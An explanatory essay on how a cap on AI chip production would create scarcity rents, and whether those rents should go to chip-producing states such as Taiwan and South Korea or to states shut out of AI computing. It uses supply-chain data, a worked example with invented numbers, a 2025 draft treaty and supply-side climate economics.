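# Who should be paid from AI chip scarcity rents: the states that make the chips or the states shut out of them

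## Which states make AI chips, which go without, and what a cap would change

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a specialised processor with attached fast memory, used to train and run AI models. AI companies use these chips by the tens of thousands, so limiting the supply also limits how fast anyone can build larger AI systems. One way to limit supply is a fabrication cap, an agreed ceiling on how many AI chips the world may make in a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would allow one. No fabrication cap is in force. Governments currently restrict AI chips through export controls, which limit who may buy them but leave total output to the manufacturers.

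A cap that held would make chips scarcer and more expensive. The extra income from the higher price is called scarcity rent. Sellers would keep this rent unless the parties to the agreement imposed a levy to move it into a common fund.

If the parties to a cap collected the scarcity rents, two groups of states would have a claim on the money. The states that make the chips have leverage because a cap fails unless they limit production, while the states that could no longer buy or afford chips could claim compensation for their losses. Money paid to Taiwan for limiting production could not also go to Bolivia, so the parties would have to choose one group or divide the money between them. What each state could claim depends on where the chips are made and where they go.

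### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, a Californian company, supplies most of the world's AI accelerators, and most of the producing states help make its chips. Nvidia designs the chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. *Pax Silica*, an analysis of American chip diplomacy by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, names Synopsys of the United States and Siemens of Germany among the main suppliers of this software.

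The finished design goes to Taiwan, where TSMC, a contract manufacturer, prints it in layers onto silicon wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run.

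The resulting processor, or logic chip, calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC uses a method called CoWoS to mount the processor and memory stacks on one base so that they work as a single device.

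Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of several of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

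| Step | Main suppliers | Home state | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | three firms | mainly United States, also Germany | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | United States | 86% | none given |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic | mainly TSMC | Taiwan | 92% | none given |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
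| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Chinese refiners | China | 99% | 9,804 |

These are mostly market figures for 2025, as they stood in July 2026. The 92 per cent figure for Taiwanese logic chips is the weakest in the table because it comes from a 2021 study. Newer evidence is consistent with it, as Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) found that chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan provide almost all the computing power behind notable AI models. In memory, the leader's 57 per cent share and the concentration index of 4,174 imply that the other two firms each hold a little over a fifth of the market. If SK Hynix is the leader, South Korean firms hold nearly four fifths.

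A chokepoint is a production step that only one or a few firms supply, so their home state can stop the whole supply chain. A producing state is one whose firms supply a step in chipmaking that others cannot soon replace. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States clearly qualify. Taiwan is counted as a state here, although China disputes its statehood.

Japan also qualifies, though less visibly. Its firms lead the world in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, but its strength is spread across many inputs, and no row of the table belongs to Japan alone. The five largest silicon wafer firms hold 90 per cent of their market and the five largest fabrication equipment firms hold 70 per cent of theirs, but both groups include firms from several countries. Japan could do the chain a great deal of harm, but it would probably find it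 harder than the Netherlands to stop the whole chain by withholding one product.

Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Mexico package and test ordinary chips in bulk, but none of them controls a critical step in making the most advanced chips. India is in the same position, despite its recent agreements with foreign chipmakers. Under a cap on accelerators, these countries would be among the buyers.

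The leverage a chokepoint gives has little to do with how much money passes through it. Akimitsu reasons that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a one per cent rise in the input's price raises the unit cost by θ per cent. If, purely for illustration, gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of an accelerator, doubling its price would make the accelerator about a tenth of a per cent more expensive, but without gallium nobody could make the accelerator at all. China has already used this leverage by putting gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banning sales to the United States in 2024. Payments in proportion to lost sales would therefore differ greatly from payments in proportion to the power to obstruct, most of all for China's gallium refiners.

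A state that controls a chokepoint can stop production, which is what a cap requires. The Netherlands could not keep the world's chip output high by itself, but it could in time help to hold down Taiwan's output by withholding machines and maintenance. A producing state that wanted to break a cap would need the other producing states to keep supplying it, which affects how much payment producers could demand.

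### Where the computing power sits

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026. Epoch AI also found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries.

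Some rich countries have little AI computing capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the European Union's share at under 5 per cent and finds no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Africa and Latin America together have 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

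Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford checked the customer websites of nine large cloud providers to see which of the providers' regions (clusters of big data centres) offered AI accelerators for hire at the end of 2024. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that 132 of the 225 regions did, across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had hardware suited to training models. The Decoder, which puts the number of countries at 32, reported that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the computing power that modern AI training needs. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

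The method has gaps. TIME noted that an earlier count of this kind missed chips held by governments and chips that technology companies keep for their own use, and that it counted regions but not the chips inside them. A country with one small region therefore looks the same as a country with a huge one. Including private and government clusters might add a few countries to the list of 33, but it would hardly change the picture for the other 150, since that picture agrees with Epoch AI's figures, which come from a different method.

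An excluded state has no firm at a chokepoint, and a cap would price it out of large-scale AI computing or bar it entirely. Most of the 150 are excluded states. Compensating them is difficult because they own almost nothing that a cap would take away. They would lose chips they might have bought in later years, and measuring that loss requires a comparison with a future without the cap, which nobody can observe.

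### States that fall on both sides

The United States is the largest producer by some measures and by far the largest buyer. Its big technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If they kept buying in that proportion under a cap, American firms would pay most of the scarcity rent. Nvidia, also American, would be well placed to collect it.

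Nvidia might not keep all of the scarcity rent on its chips. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) observes that firms controlling concentrated resources near the start of the chain can set prices. TSMC and SK Hynix could raise theirs until part of the rent went to Taiwan and South Korea. A levy on finished accelerators would therefore lead producing states to dispute whose money it was taking, before any excluded state had asked for a share.

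By the definitions above, China is both a producing state, because of its gallium, and a state that others deny the most advanced chips. It refines nearly all the world's gallium, holds 15 per cent of cluster performance and has its own maker of AI chips in Huawei, but it is also the main target of American export controls. In December 2025 Washington authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, having previously allowed only the weaker H20. By then the H200 was a generation behind, and the newest chips stayed off limits. Huawei falls far short of filling the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Access to South Korean memory therefore limits China more than any shortage of Chinese chip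 designers.

South Korea also falls into both groups. It dominates the supply of high-bandwidth memory but, on the Carnegie count, hosts no large AI cluster. A cap would reduce its memory sales and make its future clusters more expensive. The Netherlands and Japan are in a similar position on a smaller scale. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, controls no chokepoint in the chip supply chain, but it has money, cheap energy and fast construction. Under a cap that rationed by price, it could probably keep buying after poorer states had stopped.

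In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on chip supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, attended as a guest, so the group only partly overlaps with the states that produce them. India and most of South-East Asia did not join. The Elcano Royal Institute describes a split between allies, who help build the supply chain, and clients, who may buy from it on Washington's terms.

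### The cap in the 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft of November 2025 has fifteen articles. Its main restriction is that no member may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, somewhat below what developers used for leading open models in 2025. Members must also place every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, runs the system, and every proactive decision needs the consent of both.

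The cap comes from Article VI, paragraph 7 of the draft, under which the Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The draft contains no number and doesn't require the Council to set one, and either Washington or Beijing could block a limit. The cap is meant to prevent breakout, in which a state accumulates chips or factories, leaves the agreement and races to superintelligence before the others can react. Scher and colleagues want any limit to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses.

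A limit set above what buyers want produces no scarcity rent. The ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons for buying accelerators, so demand would fall along with supply. A cap inside this agreement would therefore probably produce less rent per chip than the same cap on its own, and a plan to buy anyone's consent with the proceeds should not assume today's demand.

Paragraph 4 of the same article sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips within or between member states, and a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in member states over the internet under monitoring, although the drafters note that members could prohibit this too.

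Even a member that wants to buy chipmaking machines from another member needs the consensus of the Council, which weighs the risk that the buyer will divert them or withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out or go out of date within a few years, while a factory keeps producing for many. Brazil or India could join, obey every rule and still need American and Chinese permission to acquire a chip industry. Article VIII would also restrict research into better chips and better ways of making them. Together, these clauses would nearly freeze today's list of producing states.

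None of the agreement's fifteen articles provides for paying producing states to hold down output or excluded states to go without chips. They create no levy or fund for scarcity rent. The only regular payments go from Executive Council members to the coalition's budget (Article III, paragraph 5). The agreement relies on access to chips to bring states in and, if that fails, on sanctions.

Two passages outside the articles come closest to providing for a payment. An appendix on how the agreement might grow in stages mentions, for an early stage, "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let nations benefit from AI without the cost of their own programmes. This help would be in kind, and the appendix gives no amount or list of recipients. A note to Article V says the American government could use its constitutional power of eminent domain to take over private chips if it paid appropriate compensation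 to the owners, who would be American companies and individuals.

Adding payments to this text would raise the question of Taiwan, which the drafters do not expect to sign. They suggest that it follow the example of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and inspections take place under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same arrangement could work for inspecting chip factories, but it would leave the government with the strongest claim to a producer's payment outside the membership, and China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would have a veto over the budget.

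## What a production cap costs each side, in a worked example

How much Taiwan could claim for limiting chip production, or Bolivia for going without chips, depends on what a cap would cost each of them. Nobody has measured that cost, but an example with invented numbers can show who gains, how much a levy could raise and at what point the claims would exceed it. Only the pattern in the results is useful for understanding the real market.

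### An invented market

Suppose accelerators sell for 100 − 10Q thousand dollars each when firms sell Q million a year. Firms can sell 1 million chips at $90,000 each, or 6 million at $40,000. Each chip costs $20,000 to make. Without a cap, firms make 6 million a year and earn $20,000 on each, for a total profit of $120 billion.

The price in the example is realistic, but the real market is much larger. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the cost of installing a rack of 72 AI processors at about $4.5 million. Roughly two thirds of that pays for the rack itself, which is about $42,000 per processor. Nvidia alone made a net profit of $65 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

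Economists measure a buyer's benefit as surplus, the most the buyer would pay minus the actual price. An oil company that would pay up to $90,000 for a chip has a surplus of $50,000 when the price is $40,000. Under a cap of 3 million chips, the price rises to $70,000 and the oil company's surplus shrinks to $20,000. A hospital that would pay up to $55,000 buys a chip in the uncapped market but not under the cap, so it loses its entire $15,000 surplus. Across all buyers, surplus falls from $180 billion to $45 billion, a loss of $135 billion.

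The table repeats the calculation for five caps. The levy takes the whole price rise above $40,000 a chip. All amounts except the price are in billions of dollars a year.

| Cap (millions of chips) | Price ($ thousands) | Producers' profit if they keep the rent | Buyers' loss | Levy yield | Needed to restore producers to 120 | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (output 6) | 40 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
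| 5 | 50 | 150 | 55 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 160 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 150 | 135 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 175 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

A moderate cap makes the producers richer. Under a cap of 3 million chips, they sell half as many but earn $50,000 on each, and their profit rises to $150 billion. Profit peaks at a cap of 4 million and falls back to its original level at 2 million, a third of uncapped output. Producers who keep the scarcity rent therefore need no payment until the cap falls below 2 million.

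The levy only redistributes this money. At a cap of 3 million chips, it collects $30,000 per chip, or $90 billion. Producers keep their old margin of $20,000 per chip but sell half as many, so they earn $60 billion, and the fund must pay them another $60 billion to restore their original profit. That leaves $30 billion, exactly what producers would have gained from the cap without the levy. Below 4 million chips, each further cut leaves less for anyone else, because the levy applies to fewer chips while producers' losses keep growing.

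With production capped at 3 million chips, buyers lose $135 billion and producers gain only $30 billion, so no levy could repay everyone. The combined loss of $105 billion is what the 3 million chips that were never made would have been worth to buyers, minus what they would have cost to produce. The states that agreed to the cap would presumably think averting the danger was worth more than $105 billion, but that benefit provides no money for a compensation fund.

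Suppose that excluded states make 15 per cent of purchases and bear the same share of the buyers' loss. At a cap of 3 million chips they lose about $20 billion, which the $30 billion in the fund covers. At 2 million they lose $24 billion and the fund is empty. The fund can pay both groups in full only down to a cap of about 2.65 million, a cut of about 56 per cent in output, where excluded states have lost just under $22 billion and the fund has the same amount left. Below that cap, one group or the other has to accept less. The buyers who make the other 85 per cent of purchases, in reality mostly American technology companies, pay most of the levy and get nothing back at any cap.

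### Whether producers are already charging all they can

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the uncapped industry makes 6 million chips when 4 million would earn it more. Competing firms do this because each wants the next sale and ignores the effect on its rivals' prices, but a single dominant seller would not. If the industry already made only 4 million chips at $60,000 each, its profit would be $160 billion and any cap below that output would reduce it. A cap of 3 million would cost producers $10 billion even if they kept all the rent, and a levy would never raise enough to compensate them fully, let alone pay anyone else.

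The real industry may be closer to this second case. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators. Akimitsu also cites double marginalisation, a result the economist Joseph Spengler published in 1950. When one monopolist sells to another, each adds its own mark-up, and together they produce less and charge more than a single integrated firm would. The chain from ASML through TSMC to Nvidia looks rather like the one Spengler described.

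The evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that demand exceeded supply and that the company was working with its manufacturers to expand capacity. A firm that held back output to keep its price up would have no queue of buyers and no reason to expand. Buyers also seem to be getting chips for much less than they are worth. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, a rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run, so its owner recovers the outlay in about a year. Those rents are list prices for a rack in constant use, and large customers negotiate discounts, but even a large discount would leave a gap. If a cap made chips scarcer, sellers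 could probably raise their prices a long way, as they do in the invented market.

### Which producers gain

Several firms in several countries share the $120 billion. Suppose that, of the $20,000 profit on each chip, the foundry that makes the processor earns $5,000, the memory maker earns $3,000 and the designer keeps $12,000. Without a cap, they earn $30 billion, $18 billion and $72 billion. If a cap of 3 million chips halves output and the designer, who sets the final price, keeps the whole price increase, the foundry loses $15 billion, the memory maker loses $9 billion and the designer gains $54 billion.

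If the designer in this example is the United States and the other producers are Taiwan and South Korea, the United States gains while the other two lose, even though the producers as a group come out $30 billion ahead. An offer to the producing states as a group would overlook this split. Taiwan and South Korea would want $24 billion to cover their losses, and the United States could pay them from its gain and still be $30 billion better off, without a levy or a fund. Consent would then be partly a matter for the three governments to settle among themselves.

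Someone other than the designer could keep the rise. The table shows the same cap of 3 million, in billions of dollars, first with the memory maker taking the rise and then with a levy taking it before any repayment.

| Firm | No cap | Designer keeps the rise | Memory maker keeps the rise | Levy takes the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 72 | 126 | 36 | 36 |
| Foundry | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
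| Memory maker | 18 | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| Total | 120 | 150 | 150 | 60 |

The total is $150 billion whether the designer or the memory maker keeps the rent, but the state that needs persuading changes.

Company results for 2026 offer a partial test, because AI demand exceeded supply that year and prices rose without a cap. The foundry figures come from the Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). The memory makers' figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026), SK hynix's own release (2026), and the growth rates in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. Each row compares the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

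| Firm | Home state | Operating margin a year earlier | Operating margin in 2026 | Rise in quarterly operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 51% | 59% | about $12 billion |
| Micron | United States | 32% | 81% | about $40 billion |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 47% | 80% | about $54 billion |

SK Hynix's revenue grew by about 80 trillion won over the year and its costs by only about 8 trillion, so nine tenths of the extra revenue became profit. Higher sales volume alone could hardly explain that. Samsung, the third memory maker, forecast that its operating profit would rise by more than 780 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

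Nvidia's net income rose by 105 per cent and its revenue by 103 per cent, so it kept about the same share of each dollar of sales as before. Tom's Hardware reported that the company was absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed with customers. Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent before new prices reversed part of the fall. TSMC gained less than the memory makers, and its gross margin slipped from the previous quarter as it shipped more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). The memory makers captured most of the price rises of 2026, which fits the third column of profits in the invented market better than the second.

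Memory makers would not necessarily capture the rent from a cap. They could charge high prices in 2026 because memory was among the scarcest parts. Under a cap on finished accelerators, the scarce thing would be permission to produce them. Three memory makers with factories built for 6 million accelerators would compete to supply 3 million, and the price of high-bandwidth memory would probably fall. The rent would then go to whoever held the right to make the chips, most likely the designer or TSMC, which has no rival of its own size in advanced packaging. If governments instead enforced the cap by limiting memory output, the rent would go to South Korea. Diplomats would therefore in effect decide which producing states to enrich when they chose which product to count.

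The memory maker's $9 billion loss could also be larger or smaller. It could be smaller because memory makers can switch capacity from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory, which has become very profitable. SK Hynix attributed much of its improved result to ordinary server memory. But the AI memory boom made ordinary memory scarce, as Korea JoongAng Daily noted, and the capacity freed by a cap would lower its price. South Korea could then lose far more on memory for laptops and phones than on memory for accelerators.

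Designers might also respond to a cap by putting more memory on each chip. In 2026, some SK Hynix customers were instead choosing shorter memory stacks so that a limited supply would stretch to more accelerators, managers said on the company's earnings call, which 董 (2026) covered in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. If a cap limited the number of accelerators, customers would want each one to be as powerful as possible, and the memory maker would recover some of its lost sales.

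The $120 billion excludes machine makers, because their income comes from chipmakers who are adding or replacing capacity. ASML had revenue of €11.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.29 billion, or 28 per cent, and machine sales brought in nearly all the rest. Taiwan and South Korea bought 63 per cent of the equipment by value. Many of those machines go to factories that make chips for phones and other goods, so a cap on accelerators would cost ASML only the orders that depend on AI growth. But the Netherlands would lose those sales even if accelerator output merely stopped growing, which would cost TSMC nothing because it would sell as many chips as before.

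Assembly plants lose in a similar way. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the United States imported its servers largely from Mexico and Vietnam in 2025. The wages and fees earned there are part of the $20,000 that a chip costs to make, or of the cost of the server around it, so the loss does not appear in the invented market when half the work disappears. Both countries would be asking for money as excluded states.

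### Whether a claim may count expected growth

ASML's case raises a problem with every loss calculated so far, because the $120 billion profit baseline assumes a market that doesn't grow. Real producers expect to grow and have contracts to support that expectation. Nvidia has forecast that its revenue will rise by about 75 per cent in its next fiscal year. SK Hynix said that its high-bandwidth memory and its DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, were effectively sold out through 2029, and its long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Its managers also said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, 董 reported.

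Suppose demand in the invented market doubles, so that the price is 100 − 5Q. Without a cap, firms would sell 12 million chips at $40,000 and earn $240 billion. Under a cap of 3 million, the price would be $85,000 and producers would earn $195 billion. That is $75 billion more than they earn today but $45 billion less than they would earn without the cap. Producers could describe the same agreement as a gain or a loss, and they would have good reason to call it a loss.

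Whether the levy can compensate both sides depends on the baseline used to measure their losses. At this cap, it would raise $135 billion. Measured against today's market, restoring producers' profit would take $60 billion and covering the excluded states' loss would take about $24 billion, leaving a surplus of about $51 billion. Restoring producers to the profit they expected would take $180 billion, $45 billion more than the levy raises. Excluded states could likewise count the chips they would have bought in the larger market, which would raise their claim to about $51 billion and the total shortfall to about $96 billion. The cap, price and sales are the same in both cases. Producers would first need a payment at a cap of about 1.7 million chips on today's baseline and 4 million on the expected one.

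A producer's best argument for the larger baseline is that its investors have already spent money on the growth. SK Hynix is building factories for customers who have signed for their output. But the growth forecasts come from companies that would profit from high ones, and the boom could end even without a cap. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP, in the report The Straits Times carried, that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending. If demand halved instead of doubling, firms would sell 3 million chips at $40,000 without any cap and earn $60 billion. A cap of 3 million would then have no effect and the levy would collect nothing, yet producers promised today's profit would be owed $60 billion.

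An agreement that also banned large training runs, as the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would, might reduce demand in this way. Producers would then ask for the profit they had expected before the ban, while the other parties could answer that the cap had cost the producers nothing. Any fund would need a rule for this before making any payments.

Contracts can move a loss from one state to another. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of multi-year memory agreements. If those contracts stayed in force under a cap, Nvidia would have to pay for memory it could not put into chips, and the loss would shift from South Korea to the United States. If governments let Nvidia cancel, the loss would go back to the memory makers. Either way, a claim against the fund based on sales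 forecasts from both Nvidia and the memory makers would count some of the same money twice.

### Buyers who drop out first

Outcomes differ even more among the buyers in the table. Buyers who already own chips could gain. If buyers in the invented market held 6 million older chips that worked as well as new ones, a $30,000 rise in the price of a new chip would add up to $180 billion to the value of the old ones. Owners could collect this gain by renting out their chips at higher rates, and the largest cloud companies already earn much of their income from AI hardware through rentals. A levy on new chips would not capture this gain. Most excluded states have few accelerators of their own, so their universities and firms are usually among the customers who would pay the higher rates.

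The assumption that excluded states bear 15 per cent of the buyers' loss is also too simple, because it treats them as a cross-section of all buyers, some of whom would pay $90,000 for a chip. A government or university in a poor country usually cannot pay that, however useful the chip would be. Suppose instead that excluded states still buy 15 per cent of the 6 million chips, or 900,000, but are the buyers who can pay least, between $40,000 and $49,000 per chip. A cap of 5 million raises the price to $50,000, so they can buy none, while richer buyers lose only 100,000 chips.

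The memory market shows signs of this kind of squeeze. Micron's revenue from memory for phones and personal computers was about 3.5 times higher in its latest quarter than a year earlier, according to Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026). Yet the unit that sells to makers of these devices was the only one at Micron to ship less memory, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Phone and laptop makers are not poor, so this is weak evidence about Bolivia, but it does show customers outside the AI boom paying higher prices and receiving less memory.

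Measuring surplus in dollars makes the poorest buyers' loss look small. Each of the 900,000 chips was worth at most $9,000 more to them than the price, so they lost about $4 billion in surplus, compared with the $20 billion that excluded states lost at a cap of 3 million under the earlier assumption. Once they have dropped out, a tighter cap adds nothing to this figure. The fund could then pay both groups "in full" down to a cap of about 2.1 million chips, rather than 2.65 million as in the first version, because the excluded states' poverty makes them cheaper to compensate. They would receive an average of $4,500 for each chip they went without, when a new one cost $79,000.

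## The case for paying producing states

A levy can compensate Bolivia only if Taiwan, South Korea and the other producing states agree to limit output. If they refuse, chip prices don't rise and the levy collects nothing. The excluded states keep buying chips as before, so they have no loss to be compensated for. Anyone who wants a cap therefore has a reason to negotiate with the producing states first, even if they care more about Bolivia.

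Five states could each stop a cap or badly weaken it. The United States and China would both hold a veto under the 2025 draft, and China could also expand Huawei's output outside the cap or withhold gallium from the states that joined. Taiwan and South Korea could keep their plants running at full output. The Netherlands could sell EUV machines to a country that wanted to build new plants outside the cap. Japan may be a sixth such state.

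Producing states would also have to let inspectors into their factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes a system that tracks every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled building. It also rules out secret factories for the most advanced chips, at least today, because they are too large and complex to hide. A producing state that openly declines to join would therefore be a bigger problem than one that cheats in secret.

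### What it takes to get a signature

A state signs an agreement only if it expects to be at least as well off as without it. Economists call this the participation condition. If B is the value to a state of averting the danger, L is its loss from the cap and T is the payment it receives, the state signs when B + T is at least L.

In the invented market, a cap of 3 million chips costs the foundry's home state $15 billion a year if the designer keeps the whole price rise. Suppose that state is Taiwan and its government values averting the danger at $10 billion a year. Taiwan would then need $5 billion a year to sign. If the other states offered only $4 billion, they would lose the whole cap over $1 billion, and any money they had already given to excluded states would have bought no reduction in output.

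The $5 billion figure is right only if the cap fails without Taiwan. If the other states could go ahead anyway, Taiwan could stay out, still get the $10 billion safety benefit and sell its chips at the higher price. If those sales brought in an extra $8 billion, Taiwan would need $23 billion to join. A state that can't stop the cap may therefore cost more to recruit than one that can.

Some states might care enough about averting the danger to sign without payment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that producing states would join a chip agreement because they share the concern about unsafe AI and want to keep their access to advanced chips. Experience with export controls is less encouraging. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that these controls must be multilateral but are "fraught with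 collective action problems", and that other countries are often unenthusiastic about them.

### Paying owners to leave supply unused

Nobody seems to have argued in print for paying chip-producing states to hold down output. The nearest proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, calls a recommendation and not a prediction. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the plan would have governments cap the production of computing power, sell permits and pay the revenue to citizens. Chip producers would get no share of it.

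The closest theory comes from climate economics. If a group of countries burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. If the group pumps less, the price rises and other countries pump more. Economists call this carbon leakage, and most estimates put it at 5 to 25 per cent of the emissions the group saves. In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, Harstad (2012) proposed that the group buy the rights to other countries' fossil fuel deposits and leave the fuel in the ground.

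The group would buy the deposits that are most expensive to exploit. Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and each barrel does the group $25 of harm. A field where extraction costs $55 earns its owner $5 a barrel, so the group could buy the drilling rights for slightly more than that and avoid $25 of harm. A field where extraction costs $20 earns its owner $40 a barrel, more than the harm, so the group would leave it alone. After these purchases, the other countries own only cheap fields that they would have drilled anyway, so the group can cut its own output and let the price rise without causing them to produce more. Harstad proved that, under his assumptions, the result is as efficient as full cooperation, even though some countries never join.

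This model fits chips less well than coal, which is cheap to buy out because many mines barely make a profit. In the invented market every chip earns $20,000, so retiring 3 million chips a year costs $60 billion. If half of all chips earned only $5,000 each, retiring 3 million of those would cost $15 billion. TSMC's margins suggest that few real AI chips would be that cheap to buy out.

Harstad also compared ways of paying, using a model in which identical countries first decide whether to join a climate coalition. If the coalition buys no deposits, only three countries join. If it offers each outside country enough to cover its whole loss, including the loss to its consumers, the bill is so high that only two join. If it has to compensate only the fuel producers, the bill is lower, and every country may join as long as demand responds little to price compared with supply. This is the closest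 the theory comes to comparing payments to producers with payments to buyers, and it favours paying producers. But Harstad's countries all produce and consume fuel in equal measure, whereas Bolivia makes no chips. It would be only a buyer, and the coalition would not compensate it.

### Paying through the price

*The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues, 2019), which Harstad co-wrote with eight other Norwegian economists, later described a way to pay producers without a fund. Policies that reduce demand for fuel lower its price, so producers bear the loss, while limits on supply raise the price. If governments give out extraction permits free, producers sell less fuel but earn more on each unit they sell. An extraction tax would move that extra income to governments. *A Distributional Argument for Supply-Side Climate Policies* (Asheim, 2012) had earlier used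 a model to show that extraction quotas could cut emissions without changing how income is divided between owners of capital and owners of the resource.

Free permits to make chips would work the same way. In the invented market with a cap of 4 million chips, producers gain $40 billion if they keep the scarcity rent, but lose $40 billion if a levy takes it and nobody repays them. So the levy can turn producers who would have supported the cap into opponents, and the other states must then pay for their consent.

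Permits could also compensate the producing states that lose when the designer keeps the price rise. At a cap of 3 million, a permit is worth $30,000 to a designer that keeps its old margin. If the parties gave Taiwan 500,000 permits to sell and South Korea 300,000, Taiwan would earn $15 billion and South Korea $9 billion, exactly what the foundry and the memory maker lose.

Higher prices also make cheating more attractive. At a cap of 3 million, an extra chip outside the cap would earn $50,000, compared with $20,000 before. *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* (Asheim and Harstad, 2026) found a similar problem in climate treaties that limit only demand, because the price falls and a country that defects gains more from trade. It concluded that a self-enforcing treaty has to balance limits on supply with limits on demand. A cap on chips combined with a ban on large training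 runs, as in the 2025 draft, would limit both.

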